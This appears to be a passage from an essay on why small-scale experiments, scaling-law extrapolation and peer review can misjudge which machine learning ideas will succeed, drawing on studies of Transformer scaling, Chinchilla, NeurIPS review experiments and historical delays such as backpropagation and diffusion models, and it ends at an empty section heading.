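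The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They put older parts into a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. None of the changes doubled the compute needed. Replacing SwiGLU with an older function multiplied it by 1.17, using an older way of encoding word order multiplied it by 1.44, and normalising the numbers after each block of calculation instead of before it multiplied it by 1.87. Replacing AdamW with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer, multiplied it by 1.67, and changing the schedule for lowering the learning rate hardly affected it.

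They then trained three families of models: a one-layer LSTM, a "Retro" Transformer with four parts changed back to older versions, and a modern Transformer. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. For each family, they fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute:

$$L(C) = 1.9 + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The 1.9 is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model is, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other term, the reducible loss, falls in a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and $\alpha$ is the steepness of that line. $\alpha$ was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. Most of the increase came with the switch to the Transformer, not with the later refinements.

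Because the slopes differ, the gain depends on the loss at which it is measured. The modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. The exponents imply that the gain grows roughly as $C^{0.28}$, where $C$ is the LSTM's compute and $0.28 \approx 1 - 0.067/0.093$. It therefore nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in $C$. Extrapolating to the compute of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77-fold.

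Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations for 2023. At that scale, the switch from the LSTM to the older Transformer contributes a factor of 352. The move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which changed how developers divide compute between model size and text, contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. The product is about 3,360. The first two changes, which both depend on scale, account for 88 percent of this total on a logarithmic scale, and the switch to the Transformer alone accounts for 72 percent. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

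By contrast, the total at 10<sup>15</sup> operations is about 76, even with allowances for better data, better ways of splitting up text, and mixture of experts. The fitted curves put the Transformer ahead throughout the tested range, so a reward based on small trials would have favoured it, but by far too little.

The small improvements also produced less gain together than their separate ablation results predict. Multiplying those results gives the modern Transformer a gain of 3.55 over the Retro one, but the fitted curves give only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. However, their direct comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7, so the shortfall may be much smaller than the fitted curves suggest. An agent rewarded separately for each improvement would earn more in total than the whole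 system had gained.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so that run used roughly 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. The 2023 figure lies more than 60,000 times beyond that scale. If the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's is 25 percent smaller or larger than measured, and the curves stay fixed at 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the total changes from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The scale-dependent changes still make up most of the total either way.

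The LSTM may also have been weaker than it needed to be. It had only one layer. A two-layer version did worse at every size tested, but deeper LSTMs might still do better in larger models. Training passed errors back through only 32 tokens at a time in the LSTM, while the Transformer could learn from all 128 tokens in a sequence. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. Their slope for the Transformer agrees with other studies, but they found very little research on how LSTMs scale. An earlier comparison on speech found a steeper slope for Transformers, but one on translation found little difference.

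*Algorithmic progress in language models* considered whether exponents changed over time and judged the effect negligible. But it relied on a historical record in which better methods, bigger computers and better data arrived together, so the effect of one can easily be mistaken for the effect of another in a statistical fit. König and colleagues warn that studies of existing models can have this problem. Controlled runs avoid it, but researchers can afford them only at small sizes.

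The evidence that past progress was biased towards large scales is much stronger than the evidence for the size of that bias. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias as conclusively shown, which is too strong for an extrapolation whose total can change by a factor of 70. The estimate may even be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of 2 for mixture of experts, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute. One puts it at 7 for 10<sup>22</sup> operations and the other at 20 for 10<sup>20</sup>.

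Any estimate of yearly improvement also depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Assuming a constant gain of 2, a series of ever larger Transformers with mixture of experts appears to improve by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. A reward that compared an agent's models with an old baseline would rise every year simply because the computers got bigger.

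### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Small runs misled the field about how to scale language models, as the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling shows. A developer with more compute can train a bigger model or train on more text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to find the best way to divide compute between the two. They concluded that model size should grow as $C^{0.73}$ and the amount of text as $C^{0.27}$, where $C$ is compute. With 100 times the compute, a developer would make the model 29 times bigger and use only 3.5 times as much text. Developers followed this advice for about two years.

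*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported more than 400 training runs with models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and the amount of training text should both grow as $C^{0.5}$, where $C$ is training compute. With 100 times the compute, each should be 10 times bigger. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, was trained to test this prediction. It used the same compute as Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, but four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

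Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the error to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The embedding is a negligible part of a large model but about half of a model with 10 million other parameters. Leaving it out understates the size of small models most, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla formula over the older study's range of model sizes and left out the embedding, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embedding, so even runs this small could give the right answer.

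The training settings also contributed. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced the older result by copying, among other things, its warm-up, a stage in which the learning rate gradually rises. The warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model size. Under the Chinchilla rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters needs only 200 million tokens, so its training would end during the warm-up.

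Small runs also gave little sign that following Kaplan's rule wasted much compute. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the extra compute a developer using Kaplan's rule needs to match one using Chinchilla's, assuming the Chinchilla formula is exactly right.

| Compute (operations) | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from switching to Chinchilla's rule | 1.01 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 18 |

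A team that compared the two rules at 10<sup>19</sup> operations would have found almost no difference. An agent that proposed Chinchilla's rule would have received almost no reward at that scale, even though the rule would have saved most of the compute in a much larger run.

### When the curves cross

A small trial can also rank two methods in the wrong order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that method A has a reducible loss of $c^{-0.05}$ and method B has $1.2\,c^{-0.07}$, where $c$ is compute in multiples of the smallest trial. Method A has the lower loss in the smallest trial, but method B has the lower loss once compute exceeds about 9,100 times that amount.

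| Compute, $c$ | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1.000 | 0.891 | 0.794 | 0.708 | 0.631 | 0.501 |
| Method B | 1.200 | 1.021 | 0.869 | 0.740 | 0.630 | 0.456 |

The curves cross where $c^{0.02} = 1.2$, so $c = 1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100. B does worse than A in every test below that point and better in every test above it. B needs 13.5 times the compute to match A's result in the smallest trial. When A uses a million units of compute, it uses 3.8 times as much as B needs to reach the same result.

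Suppose a research agent gets a reward of 1 for beating the existing method in a trial and 0 otherwise, and no trial is larger than 1,000. The agent never gets a reward for B. Repeating the trials doesn't help, because the result isn't due to chance, and repeats only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The agent also learns to prefer ideas that start well over ideas that improve quickly with scale.

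The trials contain evidence in B's favour. B's disadvantage falls from 20 percent at $c = 1$ to 9 percent at $c = 100$, and a reward could depend on this trend instead of on which method wins each trial. Running both methods at 1, 10 and 100 takes 222 units, about 0.02 percent of one run at a million. If each measured reducible loss has a random error of 1 percent, a straight line fitted on logarithmic axes predicts that B will be 9 percent better at a million, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. B would then appear to be the better choice at that scale, with about 97 percent probability, even though it had lost every trial.

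Adding runs at 1,000 raises the total compute to 2,222 units and cuts the standard error to about 3 points. But if the error in each run is 3 percent instead of 1 percent, the fit to three sizes has a standard error of 15 points and is nearly useless. These calculations also assume that both lines stay straight and that the irreducible loss is known.

### Fitted slopes in practice

Chen, Su and colleagues used this method at Meta in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026). They tested more than 40 changes to three kinds of recommender system. For most changes, they trained models at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of full scale, fitted a curve, and calculated the probability that the change would help at full scale. They accepted a change if it had at least a 90 percent chance of lowering the loss by more than 1 percent.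 The predictions separated useful changes from useless and harmful ones.

Some of their curves crossed. For example, giving film genres to a recommender based on Meta's Llama model made its suggestions worse when it was trained on a tenth of the data, but better when it was trained on all of it. In one case, with a much smaller model, no power law fitted the results.

However, the method saved less than half the compute of a full test. If model and data shrink in proportion, a run at 50 percent of full scale takes a quarter of the compute of a full run, and the five runs together take 55 percent. These results therefore support extrapolating by a factor of 4 in compute, whereas the invented example needs a factor of 10,000. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that an error in the slope adds uncertainty in proportion to the logarithm of the extrapolation distance, and that having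 to estimate the irreducible loss adds more.

Small experiments also need many tuning runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with as few as 4 million parameters, using randomly chosen hyperparameters. With 4 or 16 settings per size, they couldn't fit a reliable curve. With 64 the curve was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore tends to hurt small models most, which makes a method's slope look steeper than it is. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each size and left most other settings fixed, so tuning could explain some of the difference between the slopes they measured.

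Lourie and colleagues then used small models to test whether a Transformer works better when it normalises its numbers before or after each block of calculation. The original Transformer normalised them afterwards, and researchers took nearly three years to agree that normalising first works better. The new comparison took 1,535 runs, which together used about as much compute as 4.6 runs of a model with 1 billion parameters. Normalising first did better over the tested range, but the forecast for larger models depended on whether both designs were assumed to have the same irreducible loss. If they do, normalising first stays ahead, but if the loss can differ, the fitted curves cross and the older design eventually does better. The experiments were too small to measure the irreducible loss, so Lourie and colleagues relied on the results within the tested range and on how hard each design was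 to tune.

### How often small runs pick the winner

A simple ranking at one size can still work fairly well. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text. They checked how often the collection that produced the better small model also produced the better model with 1 billion parameters. Ranking collections with 150-million-parameter models picked the better of two about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and used roughly 2 percent of the compute. Eight ways of fitting and extrapolating curves did no better for the same compute. If few curves cross between the two sizes, a ranking is usually right and a fitted slope adds noise. In the invented example, the curves do cross and a ranking is always wrong, so the better method depends on how often curves cross.

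The settings of the small runs also matter. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports more than 20,000 runs. Choosing training text with small models trained at standard learning rates could raise the large model's loss by more than 0.25. When the small models were trained at very low learning rates, their rankings of the text had a correlation above 0.92 with the large models' rankings.

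Developers usually filter web text heavily before training on it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions and found that, as total compute increased, the raw text went from the worst choice to the best. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of ever doing better on the raw text than on four of the filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the raw text if they trained on it for long enough.

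These models were trained on the same text many times, so the result applies when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. For a collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text might outperform filtered text at about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, thousands of times more than current training runs use. An agent that invents better filters would deserve its reward at present budgets, but the same filters could become harmful later.

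Fitting a trend can also make a prediction worse. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) studies how many times a model should read a limited supply of text. The best count was 16 for a model with 50 million parameters. Extrapolating from that model and a smaller one gave 24 for a model with 80 million, but the best count in the test was 8, so reusing 16 would have been closer. With 520 million parameters, 8 again beat 16 in all twelve paired comparisons. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the quality of the fit could not reveal the error.

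The best-known successes of extrapolation predict how one training recipe will improve with scale, which is easier than comparing different recipes, as a research agent must. For example, König and colleagues cite the developers of a model with 67 billion parameters, who accurately predicted its performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. They report that predictions often fail when comparing different recipes, and that small runs alone can't establish whether a result will carry over to larger ones. A reward based on fitted slopes would therefore still need occasional expensive tests at larger scale to keep it accurate.

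More compute also makes scale-dependent ideas easier to recognise. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM, because its gain might still be 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a well-built one. In the smallest tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the gain was about 8-fold, and a badly tuned first attempt could have hidden much of it.

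## Did recognition come late because of weak evidence, missing hardware or the habits of the field?

A researcher who tried a badly tuned Transformer at very small scale, saw no gain and moved on would have been wrong about the Transformer without being careless. Anyone building an automatic judge of ideas needs to know how many of the famous delays happened this way, because a better judge can prevent delays caused by carelessness but not those caused by missing evidence.

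*Delayed Recognition* (Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko, 2020) lists eight causes of late recognition, including too much to read, authors who explain or promote their work badly, conflict with existing theory, and an author's low standing. Three broader explanations cover most of the machine learning cases: weak evidence, missing hardware and the habits of the field.

- **Weak evidence.** The idea was good, but nothing available at the time showed it. If so, careful people should have been unsure, and opinion should have changed soon after a convincing experiment.
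- **Missing hardware or data.** The idea could not yet work well. If so, people who tried it should have got poor results, and several ideas that needed the same computers should have taken off together.
- **Habits of the field.** The evidence existed and people ignored it. If so, their recorded objections should have had little to do with the evidence, and outsiders should have accepted the idea sooner.

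One way to tell these explanations apart is to ask what a well-informed judge could have concluded from what was available at the time. That includes published results, mathematics that anyone could check, and experiments the judge could have afforded to run, since neglecting a cheap experiment is a different failure from being unable to pay for an expensive one.

The explanations overlap, since evidence can be weak because the hardware needed for a proper test is missing. But computers get cheaper at a fairly steady rate, so a judge could often have predicted when a test would become affordable, though not its result.

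### The hardware lottery

In an essay that introduced the term "hardware lottery", the AI researcher Sara Hooker (2020) argued that an idea sometimes wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is deep learning. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large matrices, which involves many small, independent calculations. A graphics processor does thousands of them at once, while the ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s did them more or less one at a time. Neural network researchers were partly lucky that companies had developed graphics processors for video games.

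Deep networks trained on graphics processors set records on handwritten digits, traffic signs and photographs between 2010 and 2012. This timing is consistent with a lack of suitable hardware having delayed all three results. However, large collections of labelled photographs appeared in the same few years, so the timing alone can't distinguish the effect of hardware from that of data.

It is much harder to show that a good idea lost because the hardware suited its rivals, since nobody has built the computer on which it would have done well. Hooker acknowledges this difficulty. The essay gives capsule networks as a possible example, because their unusual operations run poorly on standard chips. The later tests of dynamic routing count against this example, since a faster chip would not have made the networks more robust. The inventor of almost any failed method can say that the right computer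 doesn't exist yet. This explanation deserves more weight if the method already does better than its rivals for the same number of arithmetic operations, or gains on them as the available computers improve.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's argument to current chips, which are now designed around the Transformer. This could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which generates text using ideas from image diffusion models. A research agent rewarded for speed on today's chips would learn to propose ideas that resemble the Transformer. The agent's designers could partly correct for this by counting arithmetic operations as well as hours. If a new method needs fewer operations but more time, the chip or the software may be slowing it down.

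### "The Bitter Lesson"

In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that AI researchers misjudge ideas because they treat the available compute as fixed. They build human knowledge of the problem into their methods, which helps at first. Then computers get much cheaper, and general methods that can use the extra compute overtake the specialised ones. The two general methods he means are search (trying many possibilities) and learning.

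His examples span several decades. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

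On this account, missing hardware and bad habits together delayed recognition. Researchers lacked the compute when they judged the ideas, but they could have predicted that it would arrive. Schmidhuber's figure of a 100,000-fold fall in the price of computing between 1997 and 2020 amounts to a factor of 10 every 4.6 years. A researcher in 1997 who expected that rate to continue would have predicted about 700 times as much computing per dollar by 2010, and could have asked which methods would be able to use it.

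In 1990, a judge who accepted Sutton's argument for general methods would rightly have preferred learning to handwritten rules, but would have had little help in choosing between learning methods. The Boltzmann machine was a general learning method too, and Hinton eventually gave up on it. Sutton chose his examples from methods that had succeeded, so they don't include general methods that never worked at any scale. He also counts convolutional networks as a success for general methods, although their design builds in some human knowledge about images, namely that a filter useful in one corner is probably useful in the others.

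The essay is more useful as a warning about short trials. If built-in human knowledge always helps in the short term, as Sutton maintains, a reward based on short-term results will always favour methods that use it. This is consistent with the finding that filtered web text beats raw text only until compute becomes plentiful.

### The perceptron controversy

The best-studied candidate for a delay caused by habits is the decline of neural networks around 1970. Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple network from the late 1950s, had a single layer of trained connections. With two inputs, it outputs 1 if

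$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 > \theta$$

and 0 otherwise, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the strengths of the connections and $\theta$ is a threshold. In 1969, Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such networks cannot do.

The best-known function that a perceptron can't compute is "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. To get 1 in those cases, $w_1$ and $w_2$ must each be greater than $\theta$, so their sum is greater than $2\theta$. The output must be 0 when both inputs are 0, so $\theta$ can't be negative, and $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$. The sum is therefore greater than $\theta$, and the perceptron outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, though it should output 0. A network with one more layer can compute the function, but researchers at the time knew of no good general way to train one.

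A judge in 1969 could have concluded from these proofs that single-layer networks were too limited, but the proofs left open whether anyone would find a way to train deeper ones. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would lead nowhere, but they had not proved it. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, describes how the field came to treat their book as proof that neural networks had to be abandoned. He attributes this reading to the growing funding and authority of symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and symbols.

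Olazaran supports this by pointing out that researchers could read the same results in different ways, and that the field rewrote its official history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. His doctoral thesis, *Historical sociology of neural network research* (Olazaran-Rodriguez, 1991), describes a debate that closed against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened 20 years later. The theorems stayed true throughout, so they can't explain why opinion changed twice.

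Even so, a fair judge might not have put much money into neural networks in 1969. The idea was unproven, but the field treated it as disproved. This mattered because people will occasionally run a cheap experiment on an unproven idea, but few will test one they think is impossible.

### Resistance to new ideas

In a 1961 article in *Science*, the sociologist Bernard Barber made the general case that habits delay recognition. He argued that scientists resist new ideas because of the theories and methods they already hold, and because of differences in standing and speciality. In the subtitle, he complained that this resistance had not received the scrutiny given to religious and ideological resistance. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in a letter titled *resistance to scientific discovery* (2004), dated his interest in the subject at least to Barber's paper.

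Barber drew his evidence from historical cases in which the resisted idea turned out to be right. Scientists also resist many wrong ideas, so a habit of doubting unusual claims may serve them well most of the time. To tell whether the habit does harm, someone has to follow unusual papers without knowing in advance which will turn out to be right.

Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan measured the novelty of 1,056,936 papers from 2001 and summarised the results in a column for VoxEU. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs of journals that had little in common. Only 11 percent of papers made such a combination. They called a paper highly novel if it scored in the top 1 percent of its field.

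Highly novel papers were riskier, but after 14 years their odds of being among the most cited 1 percent of papers in their field and year were 40 percent higher than those of comparable papers with no new combination. When citations were counted over less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited. Their advantage appeared in the fourth year and then grew. Moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to show a clear advantage. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with an 18 percent lower impact factor (the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles).

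These results would be a problem for any reward based on two or three years of citations, whatever their cause, but they are less clear as evidence that the field's habits delayed recognition. Wang and colleagues mention resistance from established ways of thinking, but also the extra time that other researchers may need to build on unfamiliar work. They found that novel papers became highly cited only in other fields, which might mean that their home fields were prejudiced or that the ideas were more useful elsewhere. The typical delay was also a matter of years, so it can't explain most of the decades before backpropagation was recognized. Novelty alone is also a poor guide to value. If about 1 percent of ordinary papers become big hits, 40 percent higher odds would mean that only about 1.4 percent of highly novel papers do.

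Fields can also neglect new work without any prejudice against it, because there is too much to read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. Papers in larger subjects were less likely ever to reach the most cited 0.1 percent. Those that did took a median of nine years in a subject that published 1,000 papers a year, and less than one year in a subject that published 100,000. Over the same range, the predicted share of papers that drew attention away from earlier work, instead of adding to it, fell from 49 to 13 percent.

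Chu and Evans suggest two mechanisms. Overloaded readers make sense of a new paper by relating it to famous ones, so a paper that doesn't fit gets little attention. When many new ideas appear at once, they also compete with each other, and none becomes widely known. If Chu and Evans are right, an unpromoted idea would have a harder time getting noticed today than in 1986. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 1,678 in 2014 to 9,122 in 2021.

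Chu and Evans acknowledge they can't rule out other causes, and some of their measures might change with field size for purely statistical reasons. For example, they found that the ranking of the 50 most cited papers is more stable from year to year in large fields. In a small field, the 50th paper may get only a few citations a year, so chance alone will reshuffle the list.

### Two committees for the same paper

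Peer reviewers are well-informed judges who assess new work directly. At NeurIPS, at least three reviewers usually score each paper, and the organisers accept about a quarter of submissions. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent a random tenth of the papers to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

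| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 49% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 2021 figure slightly understates disagreement because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6 percent.

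The two committees agreed least about which papers were the best. In 2021, they chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, and only 3 papers were on both lists. For 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. But many disagreements were over borderline papers. Disagreement falls to 16 percent if decisions that a committee marked as close calls count as agreement with the neighbouring decision.

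To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence modelled the score that reviewer $j$ gave paper $i$ as

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

where $f_i$ is the part of the score that all reviewers share, $b_j$ is the general generosity of reviewer $j$, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores therefore came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

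Disagreement on this scale suggests that the papers contained too little evidence for reviewers to judge their value, or that reviewers used different criteria. The experiments can't detect a prejudice that every reviewer shares, because it would lead both committees to reject the same papers. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that chose the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still be wrong.

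They also argue that inconsistent errors do less harm than consistent ones. If a good paper has an even chance of acceptance at each conference, it has an 87.5 percent chance of getting in within three submissions. But if every committee shares the same prejudice against it, resubmitting doesn't help. Random errors in review can delay an idea by months, but a delay of decades needs a more persistent cause.

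### Did the scores predict anything?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so the scores did not detectably predict citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

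Selection could produce part of this contrast. Accepted papers nearly all had high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of the quantities hardly varies. Suppose that scores and log citations had a correlation of 0.3 among all submissions, that both followed a bell curve, and that the conference accepted the top quarter by score. The correlation would then be about 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.15 among accepted ones. The first figure matches what Cortes and Lawrence found. The second is about two standard errors above theirs, so the scores probably did predict citations less well among strong papers, but the difference is smaller than it looks.

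Reviewers were also asked separately whether a paper might have a major impact. Their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, which had a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and later readers more likely to cite the paper.

Authors seem to know things about their papers that reviewers miss. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) found that authors' rankings of their own submissions to ICML 2023, another leading machine learning conference, predicted later citations better than review scores did. The two most cited papers in the data had middling initial scores, between 5 and 6, but their authors had ranked each first among their own submissions. Weak evidence therefore can't fully explain why reviewers underrated those two papers,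 since their authors had enough evidence to rank them highly. Authors may also have promoted their favourite papers harder, which would make their rankings partly self-fulfilling. Their judgement is also far from perfect, since co-authors in a NeurIPS 2021 survey disagreed about a third of the time when ranking their joint papers.

Two recent studies of ICLR, also a leading conference, have conflicting results. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) used the citation network to estimate how far each paper from 2017 to 2025 disrupted the work before it. Average review scores had almost no correlation with this measure (0.005 at most). Rejected papers were slightly more likely than accepted ones to be in the most disruptive tenth (10.3 versus 9.5 percent). A correlation this close to zero could mean that reviewers can't recognise disruptive papers, or that the measure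 doesn't identify them accurately.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that human reviewers could pick out highly cited papers. Among 126 ICLR papers, the 10 that reviewers scored highest included 5 of the 13 most cited. Random selection would include about 1 on average, and 5 or more about once in a thousand tries. The best of several AI reviewing methods found 4. The study counted citations over 12 months, while Cortes and Lawrence waited seven years. Reviewers may therefore be better at predicting early attention than lasting influence, but the samples are too small and too different to establish this.

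### Famous rejections

By 2021, the most cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 had more citations than all but two of the papers it accepted. Cortes and Lawrence don't name the paper. Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean say that their distillation paper, on training a small network to imitate a large one, was among that year's rejected submissions. The review form had only two options for rating impact: the work might have a major impact on part of the community, or it was incremental and unlikely to have much impact.

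Another case is word2vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers so that related words get similar lists. Tomas Mikolov, its lead author, has said that ICLR rejected the original paper in 2013, although the conference accepted around 70 percent of submissions that year. Ten years later, NeurIPS gave its Test of Time award to a follow-up paper by the same group.

These cases show that committees can badly misjudge a paper, but neither idea went unrecognized for long. Both papers were online, and other researchers could use the methods without a committee's permission. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 rejected papers and found that other conferences and journals had published 427 of them, often very soon after the rejection.

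A rejection may have been reasonable even if the paper later succeeded. *ReviewGuard* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on the 1,000 most cited papers that conferences had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere. Its ratings matched later citations better than the human reviewers' ratings did. According to the study, this doesn't prove the rejections were mistaken. The sample also included only papers that later succeeded, so the test can't show how many weak papers the AI reviewer would have praised.

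### Backpropagation, LSTM and diffusion models

Backpropagation had two long delays, and the causes seem to differ. In 1974, a judge could have checked Werbos's mathematics but could not have known whether the method would get stuck in poor solutions. A small test would have taken very little work, though, since Hinton later wrote his program in a weekend. The judge should have called the method unproven and well worth testing.

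Several objections Werbos remembered, such as his committee's complaint that the method was too simple, had little to do with whether it worked. This looks like habit, although most of the story comes from Werbos himself, and he also had some bad luck. The evidence was weak too, partly because habit kept people from running a small experiment. Opinion changed quickly after the demonstrations of 1986.

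Researchers in the 1990s had good reason to prefer support vector machines for practical work, but not to conclude that deep networks would never work, because LeCun's networks were already reading cheques and computers were getting cheaper every year. The best evidence that missing hardware delayed recognition is Cireşan's 2010 result, which needed faster processors but no new learning algorithm. AlexNet's success two years later is harder to interpret because AlexNet combined fast processors with ReLUs, a large new data set and other improvements.

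The analysis and artificial puzzles published in 1997 justified testing LSTM on speech and text, but not confidence that the tests would succeed. Cheaper computers, the forget gate and the 2006 training method arrived over the same years, so we can't tell from the historical record how much each contributed to the later successes.

Training old versions on newer computers gives better evidence. Klaus Greff, Schmidhuber and colleagues did something similar in 2015, when they removed one part of the LSTM at a time and retrained it on speech, handwriting and music. Removing the forget gate made results significantly worse on all three. So recognition came late partly because the idea was unfinished, and faster computers alone would not have been enough. The experiment can't show whether more interest in the late 1990s would have produced the missing parts sooner.

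Diffusion models are the clearest case of recognition delayed by weak evidence. In the years after 2015, GANs produced better images, so it was reasonable, though wrong, to expect them to stay ahead. At Schmidhuber's rate, computing became only about 12 times cheaper in the five years to 2020, and the decisive changes of 2019 and 2020 were to the method rather than the hardware. Habits may also have contributed, since the success of GANs drew researchers who might otherwise have improved diffusion models earlier, but there is no way to test this.

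### What an AI judge could do better

An AI judge need not share the field's habits. It has no reputation to defend, it can read work from outside one speciality, and its review could have shown Werbos's committee that simplicity was not a defect. But a model trained on human reviews or citations may learn the same habits. Widespread use of a single model could even make things worse, because a paper it undervalued would fail wherever people used that model, instead of having a fair chance with the next committee.

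An AI judge cannot confirm that an idea works at scale until enough compute is available, but it can treat a poor result on today's computers as provisional. It could keep a record of ideas that lost a fair test but improved quickly with scale, and request another test whenever computing becomes 10 times cheaper. Human researchers, by contrast, tend to move on to other topics, and their students may never hear of the old idea.

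When evidence is weak, even a very intelligent judge cannot reliably tell which ideas will succeed. If 10 ideas look as uncertain as diffusion models did in 2015, the judge may do best to give each a 10 percent chance and suggest experiments that would tell them apart. When one of the 10 succeeds, historians will find that the judge gave it only a 10 percent chance, but that estimate will still have been right given the evidence at the time.

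## What does learning theory say about rewards that arrive years late?

A judge who gives each of ten uncertain ideas a 10 percent chance can improve only by finding out which ones succeeded, and that may take ten or twenty years. According to learning theory, delay alone does fairly little harm to learning in a stable world where every result eventually arrives and the learner can tell which choice produced it. Learning from late rewards is hard in research mostly because research meets hardly any of these conditions.

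### The cost of delay alone

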